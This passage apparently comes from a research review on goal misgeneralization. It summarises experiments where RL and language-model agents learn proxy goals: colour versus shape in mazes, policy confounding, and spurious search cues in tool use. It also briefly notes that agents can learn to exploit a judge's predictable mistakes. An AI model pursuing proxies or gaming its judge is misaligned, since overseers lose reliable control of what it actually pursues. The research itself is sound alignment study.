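The agents in Maze II seemed to prefer colour to shape, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a weakness in the test, which they report in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. The game shrinks its screen from 512 pixels a side to 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time, so an agent that chose the gem may not have seen the line.

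The researchers built a simpler version with a 5-by-5 maze, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. Each training run took 40 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 40 hours for the original, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. The first 100 agents all learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the sequence of training levels. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated choosing an object in 80% of trials as a full preference.

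Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original study, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. Most remained competent, reaching an object in about four steps, compared with 96 for random movement. Agents trained with the same generator and reward but different random seeds therefore pursued opposite goals.

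Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute most of this to how computers store colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of brightness, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect a green line, while one that relies on the red grid detects only the gem.

But this does not explain why a red line attracted so few agents. The generator also varied the background textures, which were not evenly spread over the three colours. When the experimenters made every background black, the results for red and green lines became much more alike, and agents that had to choose between a red line and a green one split roughly evenly. The textures had no connection with the goal, and designers vary such things so that agents will learn to ignore them. In the Gaussian model,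 a parameter of this kind would not move the proxy. Here it probably influenced which of two proxies the agents came to rely on, both of them features of the goal that the generator had not varied separately.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete. An agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its preference between a yellow gem and a red line. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which appears in only one grid, and expected no misgeneralization. Given a yellow line and a red gem, these agents split about evenly between the two.

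A further 512 agents learned to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids. Only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who trains a large system once cannot know whether that run is typical. A few runs in which agents learned the right goal from a generator's levels are therefore weaker evidence about the next run than they may seem, at least where those levels don't distinguish between two goals.

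### Goals that survive a second round of training

Invariance theorists assume that the learner has data from all its environments at once. Developers often train agents in stages instead, with one set of tasks after another. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens to the goal an agent learned in an earlier stage.

Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in 8-by-8 mazes. Twelve agents trained on one object each. Another 96 trained on one object and then on a second, with 3 million steps for each stage. The other 190 trained with a distractor, an object that earned no reward, in at least some of their mazes. Brown and Young then placed every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24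 objects, whose features included one colour and two shapes that no agent had trained to reach.

For most of these pairs, training had never rewarded choosing one object over the other, so the agents' choices could have been erratic. For the 108 agents trained without distractors, Brown and Young gave each object a score, similar to a chess rating, and predicted that an agent would more often choose the object with the higher score. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences that nobody had specified.

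Shape influenced these preferences more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest. This is the reverse of Maze II, so the two studies do not support a general rule about which feature an agent will favour. The objects in Brown and Young's mazes were 16 pixels wide, which made their shapes much easier to see than a line of one to four pixels. But that can't fully explain the difference, because the objects in the 5-by-5 mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek were nearly as large and colour still mattered a good deal.

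Values from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more, and the second goal's other feature less, than if the shared feature had appeared in the second stage alone.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which each feature has a value and an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a fixed target. The following numbers come from a simplified version of their formula, in which every feature is equally easy to learn, all values start at zero and the target is 2.

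| Feature | After training on a red cross | After further training on a black cross | After training on a black cross alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Black | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The black cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, because the agent values crosses. Only 1 more is needed, and black and cross each gain 0.5. The value of red stays at 1 because no red object appears in the second stage.

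An invariance method given both stages as labelled environments would keep the cross, the only feature that accompanies reward in both, and drop the two colours. Sequential training partly achieves this by giving the cross the highest value, but the agent will still pursue red things as well. Consistent with this, Brown and Young found that agents trained on a larger number of distinct features went on to pursue more kinds of object. A second task that merely differs from the first may therefore give an agent an additional goal without removing the old one. To remove it, the second stage would need levels on which pursuing red reduces reward. Adding a red ring as a distractor would do this in the model, because training then lowers the value of whatever draws the agent away from the goal.

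The full model has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order has an effect but explains little of the overall variation. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, which is a weakness because the seed mattered so much in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's work. It affects patterns that hold across a hundred or more agents less than it affects any single comparison.

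### Unlisted proxies and uncounted environments

In the experiments on the share of exceptions, the experimenters picked a proxy and then wrote test levels that separated it from the intended goal. An agent that passes has learned to prefer the goal to that proxy. Its score is little evidence of whether it relies on another proxy that is still tied to the goal in the test levels.

CoinRun contained at least one such pair, "go right" and "go to the end wall", which led to the same behaviour in the original test. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the wall passable, and the agents carried on through it in all 114 cases where they reached it. But the training method also includes a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow, and the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference to its predictions.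 The component that chose actions and the critic had learned different proxies from the same levels, which the original test could not have revealed.

In Keys and Chests, the top right corner of the screen displays the keys that an agent is carrying. Agents occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those icons and left the remaining chests unopened. The designers had key collection in mind as a proxy, but the agents also generalised it to pictures of keys outside the maze. A list of suspected proxies would have been very unlikely to include this one.

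These studies also provide little evidence about environment complexity, because hardly any of them varied the number of environments. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, each value of α defines a single distribution of levels, so raising α from 1% to 10% makes the proxy less reliable within one environment without adding a second. Domain randomization's failure at 1% is therefore not evidence against the invariance theorems, which assume a learner that receives several labelled environments and uses the labels. Brown and Young's two stages come closest to this setup, but their agents encountered the stages one after the other and had no method for comparing them.

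The mixture of two generators did allow such a comparison. The corner always coincides with the cheese in mazes from one generator and almost never in mazes from the other, and a program could easily have labeled each maze with its generator. Even when the second generator supplied only 0.1% of the mazes, a share at which domain randomization failed in Cheese in the Corner, a learner could have compared about 1,600 mazes from that generator with 1.6 million from the first. None of the methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested used that label.

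## Experiments that use invariance methods in reinforcement learning

The invariance guarantees apply only to learners that compare labelled environments, and none of the agents in the game experiments did this. In 2019 and 2020, several groups trained agents that compared environments or different views of the same situation, mostly in small simulated tasks.

### One policy for every training environment

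*Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) adapted invariant risk minimization to agents. The method looks for a representation of the agent's observations and a policy that chooses actions from it. Together they should earn the highest total reward across the training environments, provided that no other policy using the same representation would earn more in any one of them. Sonar and colleagues hoped such a policy would rely on the causes of successful actions and ignore features that merely accompany success.

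Because this problem is hard to solve directly, Sonar and colleagues turned it into a game. Each training environment has its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of these policies. The algorithm updates each policy in turn to raise the average policy's reward in that environment. Under mild conditions, the points where no such update can raise the reward correspond to the invariant policies. They left guarantees about new environments to future work.

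In the most informative of their three tests, a policy steers a mathematical system whose state consists of 20 numbers. The policy receives 20 readings that depend on the state in the same way in every environment, plus 1,000 "distractor" readings that depend on it through a different random mixture in each environment. The distractors are useful within one environment but misleading in another. The table gives the score for steering in a new environment, where lower is better and a policy given the state itself scores 32.1.

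| Training environments | Ordinary training | Ordinary training with an extra layer | Invariant policy optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7 | 86.2 | 78.8 |
| 5 | 78.6 | 64.5 | 52.3 |
| 10 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 43.2 |

The invariance condition cannot fully explain this advantage, according to algebra that is not in the paper. For each action, an environment imposes 20 linear equations on the 1,000 distractor weights. With up to 50 environments, some policy that reads only the distractors therefore acts optimally in all of them. This policy satisfies the condition just as fully as the intended policy and earns the same training reward. In every setting tested, the number of environments was at or below the equivalent limit, so the improvement probably comes partly from how the algorithm searches among policies, which the invariance theorems don't cover. The advantage also depended on the number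 of distractors. With only 100 distractors and five environments, ordinary training with an extra layer did better.

The other two tests are weaker evidence. In a grid world where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door, invariant policy optimization and ordinary training both earned an average reward of 0.94 with key colours used in training. With a new colour, they earned 0.85 and 0.80 respectively, but the ordinary agents' results had a standard deviation of 0.12 across ten runs. The key's colour is also unrelated to which action the agent should take, so it is a distraction rather than a proxy.

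In the last test, a simulated robot had to open doors with much stiffer hinges than those in training. At the highest friction, the two methods' success rates were 81.0% and 78.2%, with standard deviations of about 13 points across five runs. Their strategies differed more, with all five invariant policies hooking the handle but only one of the five ordinary policies consistently doing so. Three ordinary policies pushed with the outside of the hook, which works less reliably on stiff doors. However, the invariance method assumes that environments differ only in ways that leave the best actions unchanged, and a stiffer door may well need more force.

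### The same state with a different appearance

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) proved more in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, but for a narrower kind of task. In a block Markov decision process, all environments have the same hidden states, rewards and responses to actions. Only the observations differ, as when someone changes the wallpaper in a kitchen where a robot washes dishes. Each observation must still identify the hidden state that produced it.

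Their Theorem 1 identifies the variables that an agent can safely rely on in every such environment. These are the variables that determine the reward and everything that influences them over time. For example, in a task where a cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but predicting later rewards also requires the velocities of the cart and pole.

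To find these variables, Zhang and colleagues label each recorded step with its environment and search for sets of variables whose relation to the reward, or to another variable already selected, stays the same. This works for linear relations if the environments vary enough, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. For images, they use a version that the theorem does not cover, training a neural network to predict what happens next while making it hard for a second network to identify the environment from the first network's representation.

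With three variables and three training environments, the linear method dropped the irrelevant variable and made no error when the researchers set that variable to new values. On new backgrounds, the neural version predicted a simulated running robot's movements better than a model trained on pooled data.

Zhang and colleagues also trained an agent to swing a pole upright, a task closer to the problem of proxy goals. The agent received an extra reading that was a multiple of a true state variable, and the multiple differed between environments. They added noise to the true variable, so the spurious reading was less noisy. With two training environments, their method greatly reduced the gap between training and test performance, compared with both pooled training and invariant risk minimization. This is good evidence that an agent can use labelled environments to discount a spurious reading,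 at least when there is only one and its relation to the state changes between the training environments.

### Two views of one situation

Visual domain randomization changes colours or textures between episodes. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained the agent in a single version of the task. For each situation the agent met, the algorithm also made a recoloured copy of the image. It added a penalty to the training loss:

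λ · ‖f(s) − f(φ(s))‖²

Here s is the original image, φ(s) is the recoloured one, f is the network's representation of an image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network therefore learns to represent both images alike. This requires more knowledge than labelling environments, because the developer must supply two images of the same situation and be right that the difference between them does not matter.

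In the pole-balancing task, the agent trained by ordinary randomisation learned more slowly than the regularised agent when background colours came from an eighth of the colour range, and did worse when they came from half of it. The size of the range did not affect the regularised agent. In a car-racing game with the full range of colours, the agent trained by ordinary randomisation failed to learn, while the regularised agents drove well on the original and recoloured tracks. Slaoui and colleagues claim this benefit only for variations within the randomised range. Their proof also covers only that range, bounding how much a policy's reward can differ between two recolourings from the chosen set.

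### What the researchers had already supplied

In all these tests, the researchers chose both the variation in training and the change at test time.

| Test | Varied in training | Changed at test | Relation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, Sonar and colleagues | A random mixture in each environment | A new random mixture | Same distribution |
| Keys, Sonar and colleagues | Red and green, stored as 0 and 1 | Grey, stored as 5 | Same quantity, outside its range |
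| Doors, Sonar and colleagues | Friction of 0 and 0.1 | Friction of 1.1 to 1.5 | Same quantity, far outside its range |
| Running robot, Zhang and colleagues | Two random background colours | Two other random colours | Same distribution |
| Pole swing-up, Zhang and colleagues | A spurious reading of 1 and 2 times the true variable | 3 times the true variable | Same quantity, outside its range |
| Pole balancing and car racing, Slaoui and colleagues | Recoloured backgrounds | Other colours from the same set | Inside the range |

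Several of the changes went well beyond the training range, but none introduced a kind of variation that training had left out. The results therefore show how well a method uses the right kind of variation when training includes it. With a designed generator, the main doubt is whether training does include it.

Zhang and colleagues prove in an appendix that the assumption matters. If a variable has the same value in every training environment, a representation that keeps it can satisfy all their conditions in training and violate them as soon as a new environment changes its value. The variable plays the same role for agents as the fixed proxy in the Gaussian model, except that it stays constant throughout training, while the proxy moved with the correct answer.

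More recent work often supplies the missing knowledge in another form. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes new experiments in which the algorithm CausalPPO closed 99.8% to 100% of the performance gap caused by spurious features in variants of the pole-balancing task. But CausalPPO is designed to ignore those features, so the experiments assume what the invariance theorems are supposed to establish.

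*Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) comes closer to testing whether an agent can find the spurious variable on its own. In a toy task with two state variables, standard agents relied on one that had no effect on the reward, and their performance fell when the experimenters intervened on it. An agent that learned a causal model correctly identified the variable as irrelevant. This is encouraging, but the task is much simpler than a mock shopping application. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), causal methods in reinforcement learning usually need additional assumptions or prior knowledge.

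### Correlations that an agent creates

The misleading correlations discussed so far come from the generator, but an agent's own habits can also produce them. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding.

Their main example is a small maze called Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start of each episode, but it always sees its own location and can remember what it saw earlier. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal at the far end that matches the signal's colour, and loses 1 point for reaching the other goal and 0.1 points for each step. The percentages that follow are illustrative and assume that the two signals are equally common.

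1. At first the agent moves at random. Whichever route it is on, the signal was green half the time, so its location says nothing about the right goal and it has to remember the signal.
2. It begins to learn a short route to each goal, going up after a green signal and down after a purple one. Suppose it does this in 90% of episodes. On the upper route the signal was then green 90% of the time, and an agent that forgot the signal and judged by location would choose correctly in 90% of episodes.
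3. Eventually it takes the usual route every time. Location now predicts the right goal perfectly, so remembering the signal earns nothing extra.
4. The experimenters put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from one route to the other. An agent that judges by location now heads for the wrong goal, while one that remembers the signal can still find the right one.

Randomising the signal from episode to episode did not help, because the agent's first move always tied its location to the signal. Adding labelled environments with different wall colours would not help either if the agent followed the same two routes in all of them, because location would still predict the right goal perfectly in each.

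Suau and colleagues define the problem by comparing observation with intervention. Under the learned policy, an agent standing at the green goal always receives 1 point, because it goes there only after a green signal. If someone placed it there by hand, it might gain or lose a point. A policy confounds a representation when the representation's predictions about rewards or next states differ between observation and intervention.

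The seven requirements all assume that an environment's distribution is independent of the learner. Policy confounding violates this assumption, because the same maze with the same settings produces different data as the policy changes. Even if a developer checks before training that no feature of the maze stands in for the signal, the agent could still create such a feature later, just by settling into a routine. The tree-chopping agent in Shah and colleagues' work also changed its own data, but by depleting the trees.

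### Keeping the data varied

Suau and colleagues trained agents in Frozen T-Maze and two other grid worlds. With the PPO algorithm, which learns only from the current policy's recent episodes, performance on the altered mazes rose at first and then fell as the agent settled on particular routes. Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from a store of older experience, did well on both the original and altered mazes long after they had found the best route. In Frozen T-Maze, DQN kept its performance when it stored the last 100,000 steps but lost it with only 10,000, because recent, nearly identical episodes then replaced the early exploration.

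More random behaviour also helped. DQN with the small store recovered when the agent kept taking 10% of its actions at random. PPO stayed robust in Frozen T-Maze when the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. But the same kind of noise was not enough in Key2Door, a corridor where the agent must fetch a key at one end before opening a door at the other.

In training, the Key2Door agent always started near the key, so it learned to act as if it had the key whenever it was near the door. In the altered version, it started near the door without the key. Random starting positions in training would probably have prevented this habit, since some episodes would then have begun near the door. Randomising a condition prevents such a habit only if it breaks the correlation the habit relies on, and randomising the signal in Frozen T-Maze did not break it.

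### The advantage function

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that using advantages, a standard part of many training algorithms, reduces policy confounding. When an algorithm reinforces an action, it can weight the update by the action's value, which is the total reward expected to follow, or by its advantage, which is that value minus the average value of the situation as the agent represents it. Researchers normally use advantages because they make updates less noisy.

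Suau's Theorem 1 shows another effect. For a state s, an action a and the agent's representation Φ, the advantage is

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

Q(s, a) is the action's value, and Q̃ is the average value of the other state-action pairs that the representation does not distinguish from this state. P is the pair's share of the agent's experience that has the same representation. A pair's advantage shrinks as the pair becomes more common.

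Suau calculated the effect for a Key2Door agent that represents only its location. When the agent is beside the door, moving right has a value of 1 if it has the key and 0 if it doesn't.

| Chance of choosing the best action | Chance that the agent has the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
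| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Even an agent that moves at random usually has the key by the time it reaches the door. If training uses raw values, each of these common cases reinforces moving right with a weight of 1, and the rare cases without the key don't correct this. If training uses advantages, the common cases soon have almost no weight, while the rare mistake of moving right without the key is strongly discouraged.

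This choice matters because each update uses a limited batch, which may contain no episode without the key. It would make no difference if every update used the exact average over all possible episodes.

In the same three grid worlds, PPO agents trained with advantages did well in both the original and altered versions, while those trained with raw values did badly in the altered ones. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, gave similar results. Suau also changed the signal in the agents' memory in Frozen T-Maze to see whether this affected their actions. By the end of training, agents trained with raw values largely ignored the signal after the first square, while those trained with advantages still used it throughout the maze.

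Most implementations of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, which removes their corrective effect. Agents trained this way failed the altered Key2Door task. Suau suggests that this explains why PPO did badly in the earlier study even though it used advantages. Larger batches partly made up for using raw values in two of the worlds but had little effect in Frozen T-Maze.

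The theorem also assumes that the algorithm estimates an action's value from the full state, for example from the rewards that actually followed. If a network learned that value from the same reduced representation, the theorem would no longer hold as stated. Suau draws no conclusion about more complex tasks and says that using advantages does not guarantee a causal representation. Reweighting also cannot supply experience that the agent never has, so a habit it never breaks in training would remain hidden.

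## Experiments with language-model agents

The agents in the maze and grid-world experiments began training with random weights. An agent built on a large language model starts with extensive knowledge about text, including what a citation or a line of code usually indicates. Its designers also state the task in words, so it needn't infer the goal from reward alone. This prior knowledge might lead the agent to the intended goal more often, but it might also make some proxies easier to learn.

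### A cue paired with web search

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that could call two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter. The training set contained 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for code. In each training run, the researchers attached one short cue to every factual question and to none of the mathematics problems. One cue was a line of metadata resembling an entry in a web index, another was a "reference" tag, and a third was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these cues affects whether a question needs a search.

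The intended rule is to search when the question requires it, and the proxy is to search when the cue appears. Nothing in training distinguishes these rules, just as nothing distinguished going to the coin from going to the right-hand end of the level.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, for 30 steps with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This form of reinforcement learning samples several attempts at each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An attempt scored 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. After training, they gave the agent each mathematics problem both with and without the cue, so any difference in how often it searched had to come from the cue. Some problems came from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and others from GSM8K, a separate set.

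| Cue used in training | Search rate on DeepMath, with and without the cue | Search rate on GSM8K, with and without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | 23.4% and 1.7% | 9.5% and 0.0% |
| Web-index line | 22.6% and 2.7% | 40.1% and 0.9% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% and 1.8% | 21.3% and 1.2% |

The untrained model's search rate never exceeded 0.4%. Agents trained on the same questions without a cue stayed below 4%, even when the test problems included a cue. So the pairing in training caused the needless searches, although their rate stayed well below 50% for every cue.

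Accuracy was a poor indicator of the extra searches. The agent answered 83.0% of GSM8K problems correctly with the web-index line and 84.4% without it. An agent can search, ignore the result and still answer correctly, so rewarding the final answer barely discourages extra searches. The answer tags lowered accuracy more (81.6% with them, against 93.4% without), although they prompted fewer searches than the web-index line.

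This proxy is narrow because it is a rule about when to use a tool rather than an aim the agent works towards over a long task. Yang and colleagues also used only one random seed per run, and the seed strongly affected results in the maze experiments on colour and shape. But all three cues had an effect on both sets of problems, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

### Why some cues had no effect

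The researchers then reversed the arrangement. They attached code-like cues, such as the header of a notebook cell or the first line of a Python script, to the mathematics problems and checked whether the agent ran Python needlessly on factual questions, which it rarely did. Finally, they swapped the cues, putting code-like ones on factual questions and search-like ones on mathematics. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the agent used a tool on the kind of question that did not need it, given as a range across cues and test sets.

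| Type of cue | Attached to factual questions (extra searches) | Attached to mathematics problems (extra Python calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Search-like | +7.7 to +39.2 | −1.2 to +2.2 |
| Code-like | 0.0 to +3.5 | −0.3 to +5.2 |

Yang and colleagues explain the difference between the columns by proposing that a cue becomes tied to a tool only if the agent learns to use that tool well. During training, accuracy on factual validation questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. Their explanation would fit the view of Langosco and colleagues that robust capabilities are a prerequisite for goal misgeneralization. But the evidence is thin, because the experiment had only one task that the agent learned well and one that it did not, and the two differ in many other ways.

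The difference between the rows of the first column is better evidence. Both kinds of cue accompanied the same factual questions equally reliably, and the agent learned to use the same tool in both cases, so the two kinds would be equally good spurious features in the Gaussian model. But the agent picked up the search-like cues and almost entirely ignored the code-like ones, probably because of what the language model had learned about text beforehand. The proofs about proxy goals leave out this kind of inductive bias. Designers could use it to decide which cues to check first, though 30 steps of training can't show that a cue with an unrelated meaning would stay harmless in a longer run.

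### Exceptions and a penalty for needless searches

With the answer tags, Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the cue went with factual questions.

| Share of cued training questions that needed search | Effect of the cue on DeepMath (points) | Effect of the cue on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
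| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The shortcut survived when one cued question in five was an exception and disappeared when three in ten were. In the grid worlds, exceptions in about a tenth of all levels were enough to remove the shortcut, even with ordinary domain randomization. This may be because following the proxy does more harm in the grid worlds. A mouse that goes to the wrong corner gets no cheese, whereas an agent that searches needlessly usually still gets the answer right. The exceptions to the cue therefore distinguish the two rules only weakly, and it may take more of them to change what the agent learns. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the threshold would be the same for other cues or longer training.

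To fix this, they added a reward for the choice of tool. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost 0.5 points for each unnecessary call. Searches on mathematics problems then fell to 0.3% or less for all three cues. Accuracy did not fall, and on GSM8K problems with the answer tags it rose from 81.6% to 91.8%.

Why the penalty worked is less clear. In training, the cue still appeared only on factual questions, so the agent was never penalized for searching on a cued mathematics problem. Under the judge's instructions, a search was necessary only if a competent model could not answer without it, and a competent model already knows many facts. The penalty may therefore have discouraged searching in general. Yang and colleagues report the remedy's results only for mathematics, where an agent that had almost stopped searching would score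 as well as one that had learned when to search. Results on factual questions would distinguish these possibilities.

The remedy also depends on the judge, because an agent can learn to satisfy a judge whose mistakes are predictable, as in the proofs of Friedl and colleagues.

### An invariance penalty for text classifiers

Yang and colleagues trained a separate agent for each level of reliability. With an invariance method, one learner would instead train on two of these question sets, labelled as separate environments. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tried this with text classifiers rather than agents.

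The experiment used DistilBERT, a small language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear layer on top. This setup is close to the linear case, where the theorems are strongest. The experiment had two purpose-built training environments, in which a shortcut predicted the label with different reliability, and a test in which the shortcut's relationship to the label was reversed. Ordinary training and invariant risk minimization adjusted the same linear layer, so only the objective differed.

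The first experiments used simple shortcuts. In one, the researchers inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout each book review, and the word agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Other experiments used text length or the reviewer's star rating as the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues also varied whether the shortcut arose from the label, from a hidden common cause, or from the way they selected examples.

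Invariant risk minimization did better in all nine combinations of mechanism and dataset once the shortcut reversed, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. With the inserted words in book reviews, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 67.2%. Its advantage tended to grow with the difference in reliability between the environments. But the method lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data.

Gender was harder to remove. The task was to tell two professions apart from short biographies, and the person's gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of examples in one environment and 80% in the other. The researchers also flipped a quarter of the training labels, because otherwise the biographies' other words would have made gender less useful. With the gender pattern reversed, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% for ordinary training and 78.8% for invariant risk minimization.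 For attorneys and paralegals, however, accuracy was 8.4% for ordinary training and only 47.1% for invariant risk minimization. The latter is still below the 50% expected by chance, so the classifier probably still relied on gender.

The method only partly removed the model's reliance on actors' names. Grunenwald and colleagues put Morgan Freeman's name in positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones, so that name and sentiment matched 100% of the time in one environment and 85% in the other. The table shows accuracy under ordinary training and under the strongest invariance penalty they tried.

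| Test reviews | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|
| No name inserted | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the review | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the review | 57.4% | 67.1% |

A contradictory name lowered accuracy by an average of 18.6 points under ordinary training and only 4.9 under invariant risk minimization. But the 4.9 averages two opposite errors. Morgan Freeman's name in a negative review still lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, while Adam Sandler's name in a positive review raised it by 5.1, so the classifier had begun to treat Sandler's name as a sign of praise. A slightly weaker penalty nearly eliminated the effect of Sandler's name, but Freeman's still lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. No penalty that Grunenwald and colleagues tested removed both effects. They suggest that the language model already had unequal associations with the two names,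 which again would make prior knowledge part of the explanation.

Their results support designed variation when designers already know the shortcut. They cite an earlier study of textual inference in which invariant risk minimization helped little when the environments were natural genres, but did better when researchers built environments around a known bias. In their own experiments, they also built every pair of environments around a known shortcut, so the results can't show whether the method would remove one that nobody had identified.

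They also describe when the method should fail. If the influence of the label's real causes changes between environments, there is no stable relationship to find. If the label causes the text, as a film's genre shapes its plot summary, the best predictor can also change when one label becomes more common. A developer who sorted agent tasks by application might have this second problem, because some applications need a search far more often than others. Applying the method to Yang and colleagues' agent would also require labels for which tool each question needs, which a reward for the final answer does not provide.

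### Training in one domain and testing in another

Developers want general-purpose agents not only to resist one cue but also to do well on tasks outside the limited range they were trained on. Two studies from 2026 measured how well agents do on such tasks. A "domain" here is what engineers call an environment, such as a whole game.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one text-based domain at a time and tested it in three others. The four domains were WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent looks for a product matching a request; Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target; ALFWorld, a set of household tasks; and SciWorld, a set of laboratory experiments. The original model almost always failed in WebShop and SciWorld, so the researchers first gave it preliminary training. The results below come from a version that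 learned to imitate examples from every domain except Sokoban during this preliminary stage.

Reinforcement learning improved performance in the training domain and reduced it in every other domain. Training in ALFWorld raised success there by 60.6 percentage points but lowered it from 38.3% to 30.5% in WebShop, from 14.1% to 9.8% in Sokoban and from 18.0% to 10.0% in SciWorld.

Training on some domains harmed performance less than training on others, and realism did not explain the difference. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved performance better overall than training on the more realistic ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues point instead to the amount of text describing each state and the length of the tasks. They ranked the training domains by performance in each test domain and added up the ranks, so a lower total is better.

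| Training domain | Average characters per state | Average steps per task | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

Four domains are too few to separate the effects of these two properties from those of other differences between the domains, and Liu and colleagues call the pattern indicative rather than conclusive. They therefore changed one property directly by adding irrelevant text to the states in about half of the training episodes. In ALFWorld, for example, the text might describe a blue wall or a monitor showing a shopping page. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same.

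With this text, combined success in the other domains was higher, in relative terms, by 7.0% after training in ALFWorld, 33.4% after WebShop and 5.7% after Sokoban. For a second starting model, the paper's success rates imply relative increases of about 20%, 22% and 30%, which are smaller than the percentages it reports. The added text mostly reduced the drop in success that training caused. In eight of the nine pairings of training and test domain for the first model, the agent still did worse than before reinforcement learning.

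Adding irrelevant text is a form of domain randomization that could break a habit based on the text's layout, such as choosing whatever appears in the third line. But adding random remarks about walls would not have made Yang and colleagues' search cue less reliable.

Performance outside the training environment also depended on whether the agent reasoned in writing before acting. When Liu and colleagues trained the same model in ALFWorld without this reasoning, it still improved by 51.3 points in ALFWorld. But its success rate in WebShop was 1.0%, compared with 30.5% for the agent that reasoned first. Both agents trained on the same tasks, so the variety of the training data cannot explain this difference.

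### More domains, but little more transfer

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 in five domains. The domains were WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world). Skills carried over well within a domain. For example, training the 7-billion-parameter model on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

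Training in a single domain raised scores there by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger one, but scores in the other four domains rose by only 3.3 and 3.4 points. Training in ALFWorld raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 34.3, whereas Liu and colleagues saw a fall for the same pair of domains. Transfer evidently depends on the starting model and the training setup as well as on the domains.

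The worst case was training on BabyAI, after which the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI gives the agent a list of available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on it. The list looks like a proxy that the generator never varies. While it is always present, an agent that chooses from it can do as well as one that works out which actions are possible.

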